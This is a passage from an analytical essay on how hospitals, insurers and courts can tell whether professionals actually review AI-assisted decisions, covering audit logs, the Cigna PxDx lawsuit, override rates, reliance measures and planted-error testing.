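Logs are more useful for showing that someone did not look. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) reports that an audit can identify who reviewed or failed to review key information, and that US lawyers can obtain logs for malpractice cases. If an anaesthetist's account never opened an allergy warning, she will find it hard to claim that she considered it, unless somebody told her about it.

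Even then, the log cannot prove that she was careless. Tewfik and colleagues note that no US statute or precedent settles how much of a large record a clinician must review. They also describe how opposing lawyers can interpret the same timestamp differently. If a doctor writes her note hours after an emergency, the defence may argue that she was busy caring for the patient, while the plaintiff may argue that she used the time to word the note in her own favour.

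### What a log of an AI-assisted decision needs

The four fields of an ordinary access log were enough for catching people who opened files they had no business opening. To reconstruct an AI-assisted decision, an inspector would also need:

- the model version, because an update may change which arteries the software flags;
- the output as the screen displayed it, including any score, warning or highlighted area;
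- the time at which it appeared;
- the final decision, stored so that an inspector can compare it with the output.

Running the software again later is not a safe substitute for storing its output, because the supplier may have withdrawn the version originally used, and a chatbot can produce different wording each time.

Here is an invented log of the radiologist who signed forty seconds after a flag appeared:

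| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:14:05 | Software version 3.2 marks a blocked artery |
| 08:14:10 | The flag appears on the radiologist's screen |
| 08:14:14 | She opens the scan |
| 08:14:31 | She opens last year's scan of the same patient |
| 08:14:50 | She signs a report that agrees with the flag |

An access log could contain only the last three rows, which would equally fit a radiologist who read the scan without help and learned afterwards that the software agreed. The second row shows that she knew about the flag before she opened the scan, so her agreement is not independent. The fourth row counts in her favour, because someone who only wanted to sign had no reason to open last year's scan.

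The logging duties in the EU AI Act do not require this much detail from a hospital, and Tewfik and colleagues note that suppliers of health records differ in what they track. A hospital that wants such a log may have to ask for it when it buys the software. Even the complete version has no row for what the radiologist thought when she compared the scans. (It would be more informative if it also held her own reading from before the flag, which requires a different way of working.)

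### AI-drafted replies to patients

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) used audit logs to study 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system between October 2023 and August 2024. An AI tool drafted replies to patients' messages. The professionals could click "Start with Draft", begin with a blank reply or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The researchers observed more than 55,000 messages.

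The professionals started with the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts improved. The median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, a reduction of 6.76%.

Logs are well suited to questions like these. A click on "Start with Draft" is unambiguous, and few professionals could accurately remember how often they clicked it over ten months. The logs also showed some waste that a survey might have missed. The tool drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to look through.

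The 24-second difference is harder to interpret. The professionals chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more often for simple questions, which would have taken less time anyway. The click also does not show whether anyone thought about the reply. A nurse who starts with a blank page may have read the draft, found a mistake and rejected it, or never looked at it. A nurse who starts with the draft may check every sentence or send it unchanged.

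Reading time is also hard to interpret. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found that AI drafts were associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. The physicians may have read for longer because they were checking the drafts, or because there was more text on the screen.

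Researchers can also measure how much of an AI draft a professional changed. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the final text, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists it among the common measures in research on AI-drafted replies. But edit distance gives every edit the same weight. A doctor who changes "twice a day" to "once a day" replaces one word and may prevent an overdose, yet she scores lower than a colleague who only rewrites the greeting and sign-off.

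The quality of the draft also affects the amount of editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts can give doctors more to edit. A doctor with a poor tool may therefore appear more engaged than an equally careful doctor with a good one.

A professional can also check a text thoroughly and change little of it. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small test with 24 cases in which physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the AI's text and rated its quality close to that of their own reports. They noticed no significant saving in time, which the paper attributes to their having to verify the whole text whether or not it contained errors. If that explanation is right, the edits show very little of the checking they did.

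### The Cigna case

The best-known dispute about review times concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment during two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. ProPublica relied on company documents and interviews with former officials.

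Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to ProPublica, Cigna's system let doctors do this without opening the patient's file. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, published by Becker's Payer Issues, repeats what a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica: "We literally click and submit." The doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims.

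Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna says PxDx finds claims that lack the diagnosis codes or other criteria that its coverage policies require for a given test or treatment, and sends them to a doctor for sign-off. In its formal answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Matching codes against a list does not require AI, but PxDx raises the same question of evidence as an AI system would, because software proposes a denial and a doctor approves it.

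Several people with health plans that Cigna administers sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. The two sides summarised their positions in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a document for planning the case. The plaintiffs allege that:

- Cigna denied thousands of claims in batches, without evaluating each patient's claim;
- its doctors only rubber-stamped the denials, although Cigna had represented that physicians would decide what was medically necessary;
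- Cigna thereby broke its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and California's law against unfair competition.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims even if it were right. According to Cigna, doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could then approve the denial. It says they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. Cigna also says that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services, that its denial letters gave patients specific reasons, and that its doctors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the treatment was necessary.

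On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit continue. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) considered only whether the plaintiffs had stated a plausible legal claim, not whether their allegations were true. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx.

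Drozd allowed the other three to pursue Cigna for breach of its duties under ERISA, and some of them to use California's unfair competition law as well. The plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors are the ones who use PxDx. According to Courthouse News, Drozd rejected this argument, holding that a plan worded this way does not let an algorithm decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

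On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of three million people, according to Hoff (2026), a reporter for the legal news service Law360. Certification would let a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone. The plaintiffs argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Cigna had already objected that the reasons for denial differ by service and by claim.

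This disagreement affects what the logs could prove. If Cigna's doctors handled all the claims with the same few clicks, totals from the logs would be evidence about every member of the class. But if some doctors opened some files, a total would not show whose files they opened. The logs might also settle the argument over the 1.2 seconds, if both sides can agree when the review of one claim in a batch of fifty begins and ends.

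### Why a short time is stronger evidence than a long one

If ProPublica's figures are right, they are very strong evidence that the doctors did not read the files. If reading a patient's file takes at least a minute, the doctors could have read at most 6,000 files in a hundred hours, or 2% of the 300,000, however they divided their time. At least 98% of the patients would then have had their claims denied by someone who had not read their file.

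Whether this means the doctors failed to do their job depends on what the job was. A doctor who only had to compare a diagnosis code with a list didn't need the file, although even that comparison would be hard to make in 1.2 seconds. But a glance at the code would not be enough if she had to judge whether the patient needed the treatment. Any estimate of the shortest plausible time has to be based on the task as the law or contract defines it.

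Long times are much weaker evidence, because there are many ways to spend a long time on a file without thinking about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that radiologists engage with 70% of the flagged scans they sign. They sign 2% of the scans they engage with in under ten seconds, and 50% of the others. Out of 1,000 reports, this gives:

| Time before signing | Engaged | Not engaged | Share engaged |
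|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 14 | 150 | 9% |
| 10 seconds or more | 686 | 150 | 82% |

A short review time lowers the probability of engagement from 70% to 9%, while a longer one raises it only to 82%. An even longer time is not necessarily stronger evidence of engagement, because a radiologist who takes ten minutes over a scan may be studying a difficult case or may have been interrupted.

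The short time is evidence against careful review only if the log covers every place where she could have examined the case. She may have discussed the scan at a morning meeting, or looked at it on a colleague's workstation and then signed the report at her own. An inspector should therefore ask about a single eight-second entry before drawing a conclusion from it. Review outside the log is far less likely to explain 300,000 such entries.

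The forty-second radiologist falls between these extremes, so her time alone doesn't show whether she recognised an obvious blockage or simply trusted the flag.

### Override rates

An override rate is the share of AI outputs that a professional changes or rejects. It looks like a natural test for rubber-stamping, since someone who approves everything has a rate of zero.

Suppose a radiologist reviews 1,000 yes-or-no outputs from software with an error rate of 5%, so that 50 of them are wrong. If she overrides two, she has caught at most two errors and let at least 48 through. If she overrides 50, she may have caught all of them, but she may also have picked 50 cases at random. Random overrides would catch 2.5 errors on average and reverse 47.5 correct outputs:

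| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs reversed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Overrides two, both wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 952 |
| Overrides fifty at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 905 |
| Overrides exactly the errors | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |

The reviewers in the last two rows have the same override rate, but one decides every case correctly and the other does worse than the software alone.

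With e, c and f as before (the error rate, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs reversed), the override rate r is

r = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Even if a hospital knows r and e, it has one equation with two unknowns, so it can only calculate an upper limit for c, which is r ÷ e. For the radiologist with two overrides, r is 0.2% and e is 5%, so she caught at most 4% of the errors. For the one with fifty, the limit is 100%, so c could be anything from 0% to 100%.

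A low override rate can therefore show that a reviewer is not catching errors, but only if someone knows how many errors the software made. If it was wrong in two of the 1,000 cases, two overrides could be a perfect result. Hospitals seldom know the software's error rate for their own patients, and a published trial may have tested it on easier or harder scans. A reviewer who misses 48 errors may still have examined every case and found the wrong outputs convincing, as some of the physicians in Pakistan may have.

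A high override rate can also be a sign of inattention. Tewfik and colleagues describe warnings about drug interactions that appear even when the risk is negligible. Poorly designed warnings contribute to high override rates and to alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they see too many alerts. A doctor who dismisses every warning without reading it has an override rate of 100%. The easiest response to a draft report is to accept it, but the easiest response to a pop-up warning is often to dismiss it, so an override rate means little unless one knows which response takes less effort.

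### Meeting a target without thinking

A hospital or insurer could respond by setting targets for reviewers, such as spending at least a minute on each case or overriding about as many outputs as the software gets wrong.

A minimum review time would stop the fastest approvals, but a reviewer could satisfy it by opening a file, answering her email and coming back to sign. Better detection of activity would not help much. Under Cerner's rule, a few clicks a minute are enough to count as active, while under Epic's, a reviewer who reads a difficult letter without touching the mouse might not meet the minimum.

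Doctors would be strongly tempted to meet a one-minute target without reading the claims. Spending a minute on each of 300,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, fifty times the total calculated from ProPublica's figures. Unless the employer also hires more doctors or sends them fewer claims, the doctors can hardly meet the target by reading.

Once everyone knows the minimum, the times also lose their value as evidence. In the invented department, half of the unengaged reports took ten seconds or more. If that share rose to 95% after the hospital announced a ten-second minimum, a report that met the minimum would have a 71% chance of coming from an engaged radiologist, compared with 70% before anyone looked at the log.

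An override target could do more damage, because it changes decisions. A reviewer who has to override 5% of outputs can reverse every twentieth one, which on average replaces a right result with a wrong one for 47.5 patients in 1,000. A more considerate reviewer will look for harmless changes, such as rounding a measurement up by a millimetre. An editing target also encourages trivial changes, because a new greeting on every letter would meet it.

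Some patterns are harder to produce without thinking. A hospital could check whether a radiologist spends longer on difficult scans than on easy ones, whether she opens an earlier scan when the AI's flag conflicts with the patient's symptoms, and whether her overrides fall mainly on outputs that later proved wrong. To fake the last pattern, she would have to identify the wrong outputs, which is what her review is meant to do. But a hospital can only check for that pattern where a later test or operation reveals the right answer, and a radiologist may need to review hundreds of such cases before her overrides include enough wrong outputs to distinguish skill from luck.

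## Can a workflow be designed to test engagement?

A hospital can arrange its radiologists' work so that careful and careless readers leave different records. It could ask a radiologist for her own conclusion before she sees the AI's output, or plant errors in the output and count how many she catches. The hospital can learn more this way than by studying its existing logs, which record only what radiologists happened to click.

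### Recording a first judgement

For a scan that may show a blocked artery, the procedure would go like this:

1. The radiologist opens the scan while the software keeps its output hidden.
2. She enters her own conclusion, and the software locks the entry and stores the time.
3. The software shows its output.
4. She makes her final decision, which the software also stores.

The locked entry records the radiologist's first judgement. Mock jurors were easier on a radiologist who had read the scan once before seeing the AI's result. The hospital can also use the entry to see what a radiologist did when the AI disagreed with her.

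*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into a measure of reliance. The procedure came from psychologists who study how people use advice from other people. AI researchers had often counted only how frequently people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, which credits a person for following advice that matched what she already thought.

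In an invented example, a radiologist reads 400 scans in this way, answering "blocked" or "not blocked", and later tests establish the right answer for every patient:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her first judgement right | 340 | 20 |
| Her first judgement wrong | 30 | 10 |

In 350 of these cases, she and the AI gave the same answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because agreement does not show whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment. If both were wrong and her final answer was right, she relied on neither.

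That leaves 50 disagreements, which give two rates:

- switching rate = cases in which she changed to the AI's correct answer ÷ cases in which only the AI was right
- holding-firm rate = cases in which she kept her correct answer ÷ cases in which only she was right

If a professional switches to the AI's answer in 27 of the 30 cases where only the AI was right, her switching rate is 90%. If she keeps her own answer in 8 of the 20 cases where only she was right, her holding-firm rate is 40%. Schemmer and colleagues call these rates relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

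The radiologist gave way in 39 of the 50 disagreements, including 12 of the 20 in which she had been right, which points to deference. The 90% alone would suggest that she was willing to learn from the software. Her accuracy would not have revealed the deference either. Assuming she kept her answer whenever the AI agreed with it, she made 375 correct decisions, compared with 360 on her own and 370 for the AI.

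The 350 agreements still show that she could usually reach the right answer without help, but they don't show whether she examined the AI's output afterwards. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

### Telling good advice from bad

A radiologist can easily get a perfect score on one of the two rates. If she never changes her mind, she holds firm 100% of the time, and if she always follows the AI, she switches 100% of the time. If she switches at random in 30% of disagreements, her switching rate will be about 30% and her holding-firm rate about 70%.

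In all three cases, the two rates add up to 100% because the person's decision to switch doesn't depend on whether the AI is right. A total above 100% shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. The radiologist in the example switched in 90% of the cases where the AI was right and kept her own answer in 40% of those where it was wrong, for a total of 130%. She often deferred to the AI, but she was more likely to do so when it was right.

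This calculation changes how one interprets Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, answering once before seeing the AI's answer and once after. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers selected the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced that answer.

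| | Switching rate | Holding-firm rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 29.59% | 71.87% | 101.46% |
| AI's answer with highlighted words | 38.87% | 69.45% | 108.32% |

Participants seem to have stuck to their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong, since they gave up correct answers 28.13% of the time and incorrect answers only slightly more often. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.87% of correct answers that participants kept as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice fairly well. Participants may have had little ability to judge the advice, because their first answers were right only about 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Highlighting helped them somewhat, although the rise in switching was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

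Other experiments show why it is risky to report one rate without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations containing examples switched to correct advice more often than people whose explanations only listed influential features. But they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by a few percentage points, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

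A low holding-firm rate does not prove that a radiologist failed to think, either. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to spot, from random errors, which don't. If the software fails at random and nothing on the scan reveals the mistake, studying the scan longer will not help her. She would do best to follow whichever of the two is right more often. In the invented example, the AI was right in 30 of the 50 disagreements, so she would do best to follow it.

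*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. Researchers could then distinguish losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by being unable to tell one kind of case from another. A radiologist who cannot tell the cases apart may need better images or more training, and telling her to concentrate would not help.

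Anyone comparing a hospital's figures with published ones also has to check the definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists three names for changing a wrong answer to the AI's correct one: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". It finds only limited research on whether these measures are valid across fields.

### Radiographers who changed their minds

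Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tried a similar sequence on people with relevant training: 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, mostly in the UK and Ireland. Radiographers take X-rays, and in the UK some also report on the results.

Each participant received three examinations chosen at random from a set of 21, all showing a part of the arm or hand. They first decided whether each image showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. They could change their answer after seeing the heatmap and again after seeing the diagnosis. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. In one case, it gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

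After the AI gave its diagnosis, students reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time and qualified radiographers 19.3% of the time. Students were also more likely to report that they had reconsidered their diagnosis but kept it (27.0% compared with 12.9%). Someone who does this has engaged with the AI's output, but a log of final decisions would show no change.

Accuracy changed as follows between the first judgement and the final one:

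| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Qualified radiographers changed their minds less often, yet they gained slightly more from correct advice and lost less to wrong advice. This would fit their being better at judging the AI's output, but the evidence is thin. Across all participants, the change in accuracy was statistically significant when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. Participants used their own devices, and about four in ten viewed the X-rays on a phone, which may help explain why participants' first answers were right only about half the time.

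The figures are also net changes for whole groups. If ten people abandoned a correct answer and six abandoned a wrong one, the table would show only a loss of four. Switching and holding-firm rates report the two kinds of change separately.

We also can't be sure that the AI caused the improvement. Participants first saw the images one at a time and had seen the whole set by the time the AI's diagnosis appeared, so some may have noticed a fracture because they looked again. A hospital could check for this by asking for a second answer on some scans without showing the AI's output. If radiologists change their answers just as often on those scans, the second look explains the changes.

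Everyone in the radiography study and the hotel-review experiment made a first judgement before seeing the AI's output. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the output straight away, so we cannot tell from them whether committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice. Any protection is evidently incomplete, because wrong guidance still overturned some correct initial assessments in the pathology experiment. Committing first might also do harm, since Rainey and colleagues suggest that radiographers who distrust AI may become anchored to their initial decision.

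### When a first judgement is worth little

If recording a first judgement adds one minute to each of 100 scans, a radiologist loses more than an hour and a half of her day. A hospital could reduce this time by hiding the AI's output on only one scan in ten. But the radiologist could tell from the missing output which scans the hospital was using to check on her, and she might read those more carefully than the other ninety.

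Hiding the AI's flag until the radiologist has finished is especially awkward in stroke care, because it may lose some of the minutes that early detection is supposed to save. The department could send the flag to the stroke team at once and hide it only from the radiologist, but a colleague may well reveal it by phoning to ask about the blocked artery.

A first judgement is no longer independent if the professional can see the AI's output elsewhere, even indirectly. For example, if software moves flagged scans to the top of the list, the professional can tell from a scan's position that it was flagged. Judges can get around the procedure even more easily. A court can hide its official drafting tool until a judge enters a provisional view, but it cannot stop her from pasting the briefs into a chatbot at home.

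Still, a locked, time-stamped entry in his own words would have helped the judge in Cartagena who consulted ChatGPT show that he had decided first. It would have been much better evidence than the order of paragraphs in his judgment, though it would not have ruled out an earlier, unlogged chatbot conversation.

A busy radiologist may also enter whatever gets her to the AI's output fastest. Most scans are normal, so "not blocked" is a good guess. In another invented example, she reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a blocked artery. The AI finds 90 of the blockages and wrongly flags 45 of the other scans. She enters "not blocked" every time without looking, then adopts the AI's answer:

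- Her first judgements are right 90% of the time.
- Her switching rate is 100%, because she accepts all 90 correct flags.
- Her holding-firm rate is 0%, because she also accepts all 45 false ones.
- Her first judgements miss every one of the 100 blockages.

The last two figures show that she is guessing, while the first two make her look excellent. A hospital can make guessing less useful by asking for something more specific, such as which artery is blocked and where, because an invented location would often be wrong. But detailed entries take longer, and someone who enters "not blocked" has no location to give.

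All of these calculations require a known right answer. A later scan or an operation may supply one, but hospitals follow up some patients more closely than others, so they may never discover a blockage that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Rainey and colleagues used the consensus of three to five existing reports as their right answer. (Having two professionals read the same case is a method in its own right, with its own problems.)

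The disagreements also accumulate slowly. If a radiologist is right on 90% of scans, the AI is right on 95% and their errors are independent, she will be right and the AI wrong in 4.5% of cases. She would have to read about 440 scans to produce 20 such cases. If she kept her answer in 8 of those 20, the 95% confidence interval would be about 19% to 64%, so her true rate could be poor or reasonably good.

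### Planting errors

A hospital can test reviewers with planted errors instead of waiting for the AI to make mistakes. A planted error is a known mistake that someone puts into the work to see whether the reviewer catches it. For example, the hospital might take a scan that clearly shows open arteries, attach a flag for a blockage, and add it to a radiologist's list. She catches the error if she rejects the flag. If she signs the report instead, the software stops it and tells her that the flag was a test.

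Catching a planted error can be strong evidence of engagement, because it is hard to correct a mistake without noticing it. With invented figures, suppose that radiologists engage with 70% of flagged scans, that they catch 80% of planted errors when engaged, and that they catch 10% by luck or at a glance when not engaged. Among 1,000 planted errors:

| | Engaged | Not engaged | Share engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
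| Caught | 560 | 30 | 95% |
| Missed | 140 | 270 | 34% |

A catch raises the probability of engagement from 70% to 95%. A miss lowers it to 34%, which is far from conclusive, since about a third of misses come from radiologists who examined the scan and got it wrong. Either result is only a sample of how the radiologist works and cannot show what she did with the next patient's scan.

Biro and colleagues tested doctors in this way in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the set-up: 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

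- a misspelled medicine name;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with the sick child. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of physicians sent the faulty reply unedited. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

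If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, at least four edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians would have looked like active reviewers in a log of edits. They may have read the draft with some care, perhaps to improve its tone, without asking whether the medical advice was right.

Physicians could also miss different errors for different reasons. One who overlooked the signs of a blood clot may have stopped paying attention. One who left the outdated vaccination advice alone may have read every word but not known the current recommendation. Others may have noticed the misspelled medicine but left it because they thought the patient would understand. A tester could separate ignorance from inattention by later asking the same physicians what the current vaccination advice is.

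The exercise was a simulation with fictitious replies, so the physicians had less reason to be careful than they would with a real child. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and such frequent errors may make physicians suspicious sooner than they would be in practice. The researchers, however, thought the many correct drafts might have reduced the physicians' vigilance.

### Projected bombs at airports

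Airport security has much longer experience with planted errors than medicine. Screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to some of these X-rays. The software records whether the screener reports the threat and gives her feedback, which she would otherwise rarely get.

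At many airports in the European Union, a screener who detects less than a minimum share of projected threats must take remedial training. She can return to screening only after passing a test on interpreting X-ray images.

The United States took time to get the system working. According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was not using projected threats in 2003 but planned to activate the system fully, with many more images than before. More than a decade later, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that airports had not sent complete results to the TSA's national database, which limited the agency's ability to use them for training. The TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

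At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of projected threats on average, while the physicians in Biro's exercise missed about two-thirds of the errors. Screeners can look for the recognisable shape of a gun, whereas a physician has to notice that a warning about a blood clot is missing. Screeners also get regular practice and know that tests are part of the job. Their higher detection rate therefore does not show that they are more conscientious than the physicians.

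Projected threats test only whether a person finds a dangerous object in an image. An AI-assisted decision adds advice to the image, so a hospital also needs to know whether the radiologist will contradict the software when it is wrong. The hospital could test for both forms of automation bias by planting a false flag on a normal scan and removing a correct flag from a scan that shows a bleed.

In both settings, the tester has to count false alarms as well as hits, because a screener can catch every projected bomb by sending every bag for a search, and a radiologist can catch every false flag by rejecting all of the flags.

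### How many planted errors are enough?

Four errors are too few to judge one person. Someone who catches half of all errors has a 1 in 16 chance of catching four out of four, or about 6%. And someone who catches 80% of errors will miss at least one of the four more often than not:

| True catch rate | Chance of catching 4 out of 4 | Chance of catching at least 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5% |
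| 80% | 41% | 68% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |

The more people take the test, the more likely it is that someone will get a perfect score by luck. If all 20 physicians in Biro's exercise had been equally good, each with a one-in-three chance of catching each error, independently, there would still have been about a 22% chance of at least one perfect score. The physician who corrected all four errors may well have been more careful than her colleagues, but four drafts are too few to establish that.

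Ten planted errors give a better estimate, but the range is still wide. If a radiologist catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from roughly 44% to 97%, so the hospital could not rule out that she misses more than half. If she catches 48 out of 60, the interval narrows to about 68% to 89%. If the hospital plants one error in every 50 scans, it needs 3,000 scans to plant 60.

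A hospital can assess its whole department long before it can assess any one radiologist. If thirty radiologists each face four planted errors, the hospital gets 120 results, enough to show whether the department usually notices false flags. Four results are too few to judge one radiologist, so setting a minimum individual score would fail many careful radiologists and pass some careless ones.

The errors also have to be similarly hard to spot, or the hospital has to know how hard each one is. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, each threat image appeared in an average of about 376 bags over a year, so the researchers could calculate how often screeners missed it. Few hospitals could show the same planted scan to that many radiologists, and the radiologists would probably start to recognise it.

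### Safety and consent

Unlike a projected bomb, which exists only on the screen, a planted error in medicine could reach a patient. If a radiologist accepts a false flag and the report leaves the hospital's system before anyone intervenes, a surgeon may prepare to remove a clot that isn't there. Relying on a later review to catch the mistake would be reckless. The two federal judges' orders of 2025, which contained unintentional errors, went out before their usual reviews. The software has to block a test report until it has revealed the error to the radiologist and the radiologist has corrected it.

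Archived scans are safer to test with than live ones, since no patient is waiting for the result. Messages from invented patients are safer still. But a radiologist may notice that the patient in an archived scan has no appointment, or that last year's scan is missing. The more thoroughly she investigates a case, the more likely she is to discover it is a test, so the hospital might have to exclude some of its most engaged radiologists from the results.

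Tests can also interfere with real work. A radiologist who sees a strange flag may assume it is planted and dismiss it when the software has actually found something unusual. And reading archived scans takes time away from patients.

Whether the hospital needs consent depends on what it plants. Staff could agree in advance to a certain number of tests without knowing when they will come, which seems fair if the hospital explains who will see the results and what they can lead to. But when the hospital alters the AI's output on a patient's own scans, the patient takes on a risk, however small, so that the hospital can assess its staff, and therefore has a strong claim to be asked.

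Planted errors seem unsuitable for courts outside training. Someone would have to insert a false citation into a draft judgment in a pending case and record whether the judge noticed. That person would be secretly testing a judge whom the law protects even from questions about how she reached her decision. A judge could volunteer for an exercise with invented files, but she would then know that someone was checking.

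### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors are only useful if people respond to them as they would to real ones. Airports have struggled to make planted threats realistic despite years of practice. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats. By these ratings, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object in the bag or lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. Screeners also described guns placed on top of a small purse, an unrealistic hiding place.

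When the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had a flaw or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, because screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic. They also warn that screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. If that happened, a high hit rate would partly reflect skill at recognizing test images.

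Planted AI errors could have the same defect. A misspelled drug name is easy to insert, but a doctor used to finding misspellings may start proofreading the drafts instead of thinking about the patient. The mistakes that matter most are often plausible and fit the surrounding text, as the advice about a stomach virus did.

The most realistic source of planted errors is the AI's own past mistakes. A hospital could save its software's wrong outputs and plant them in other reviewers' work. But it can save only the errors somebody has discovered. It would miss those that fooled everyone and that no later test exposed, so reviewers may do better on planted errors than on the real ones they face.

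The frequency of real errors is harder to imitate. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that airports project images of threats partly to make threats less rare. That may be good for security, but the test then changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. A radiologist who sees planted errors every day may catch 80% of them, and then miss most of the real errors in a department that plants none.

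### Using both designs together

A hospital could combine the two designs by recording the radiologist's first judgement on an archived scan and then deliberately showing her a wrong AI output. If her first judgement was right, the hospital has a case in which only she was right, and it can see whether she keeps her answer. The hotel-review experiment did something similar by choosing reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time would need to read perhaps 22 archived scans to produce twenty such cases, instead of 440 ordinary ones.

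The combined test also helps explain a miss. If she entered "not blocked" and then signed "blocked", she first read the scan correctly and the AI changed her mind. If she entered "blocked" from the start, she misread the scan on her own. With a planted error alone, both cases would look like the same failure.

A radiologist would know she was being tested if every scan had a wrong flag, so the hospital would have to mix in correct flags and spread the wrong ones over weeks. It would also need scans for which the right answer is certain. A court could store a judge's provisional sentence of six years, show her an AI recommendation of nine, and record her final sentence of eight. The record would show that the AI had probably influenced her, but there is no known correct sentence to compare with hers.

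## What do peer review and clinical audit add?

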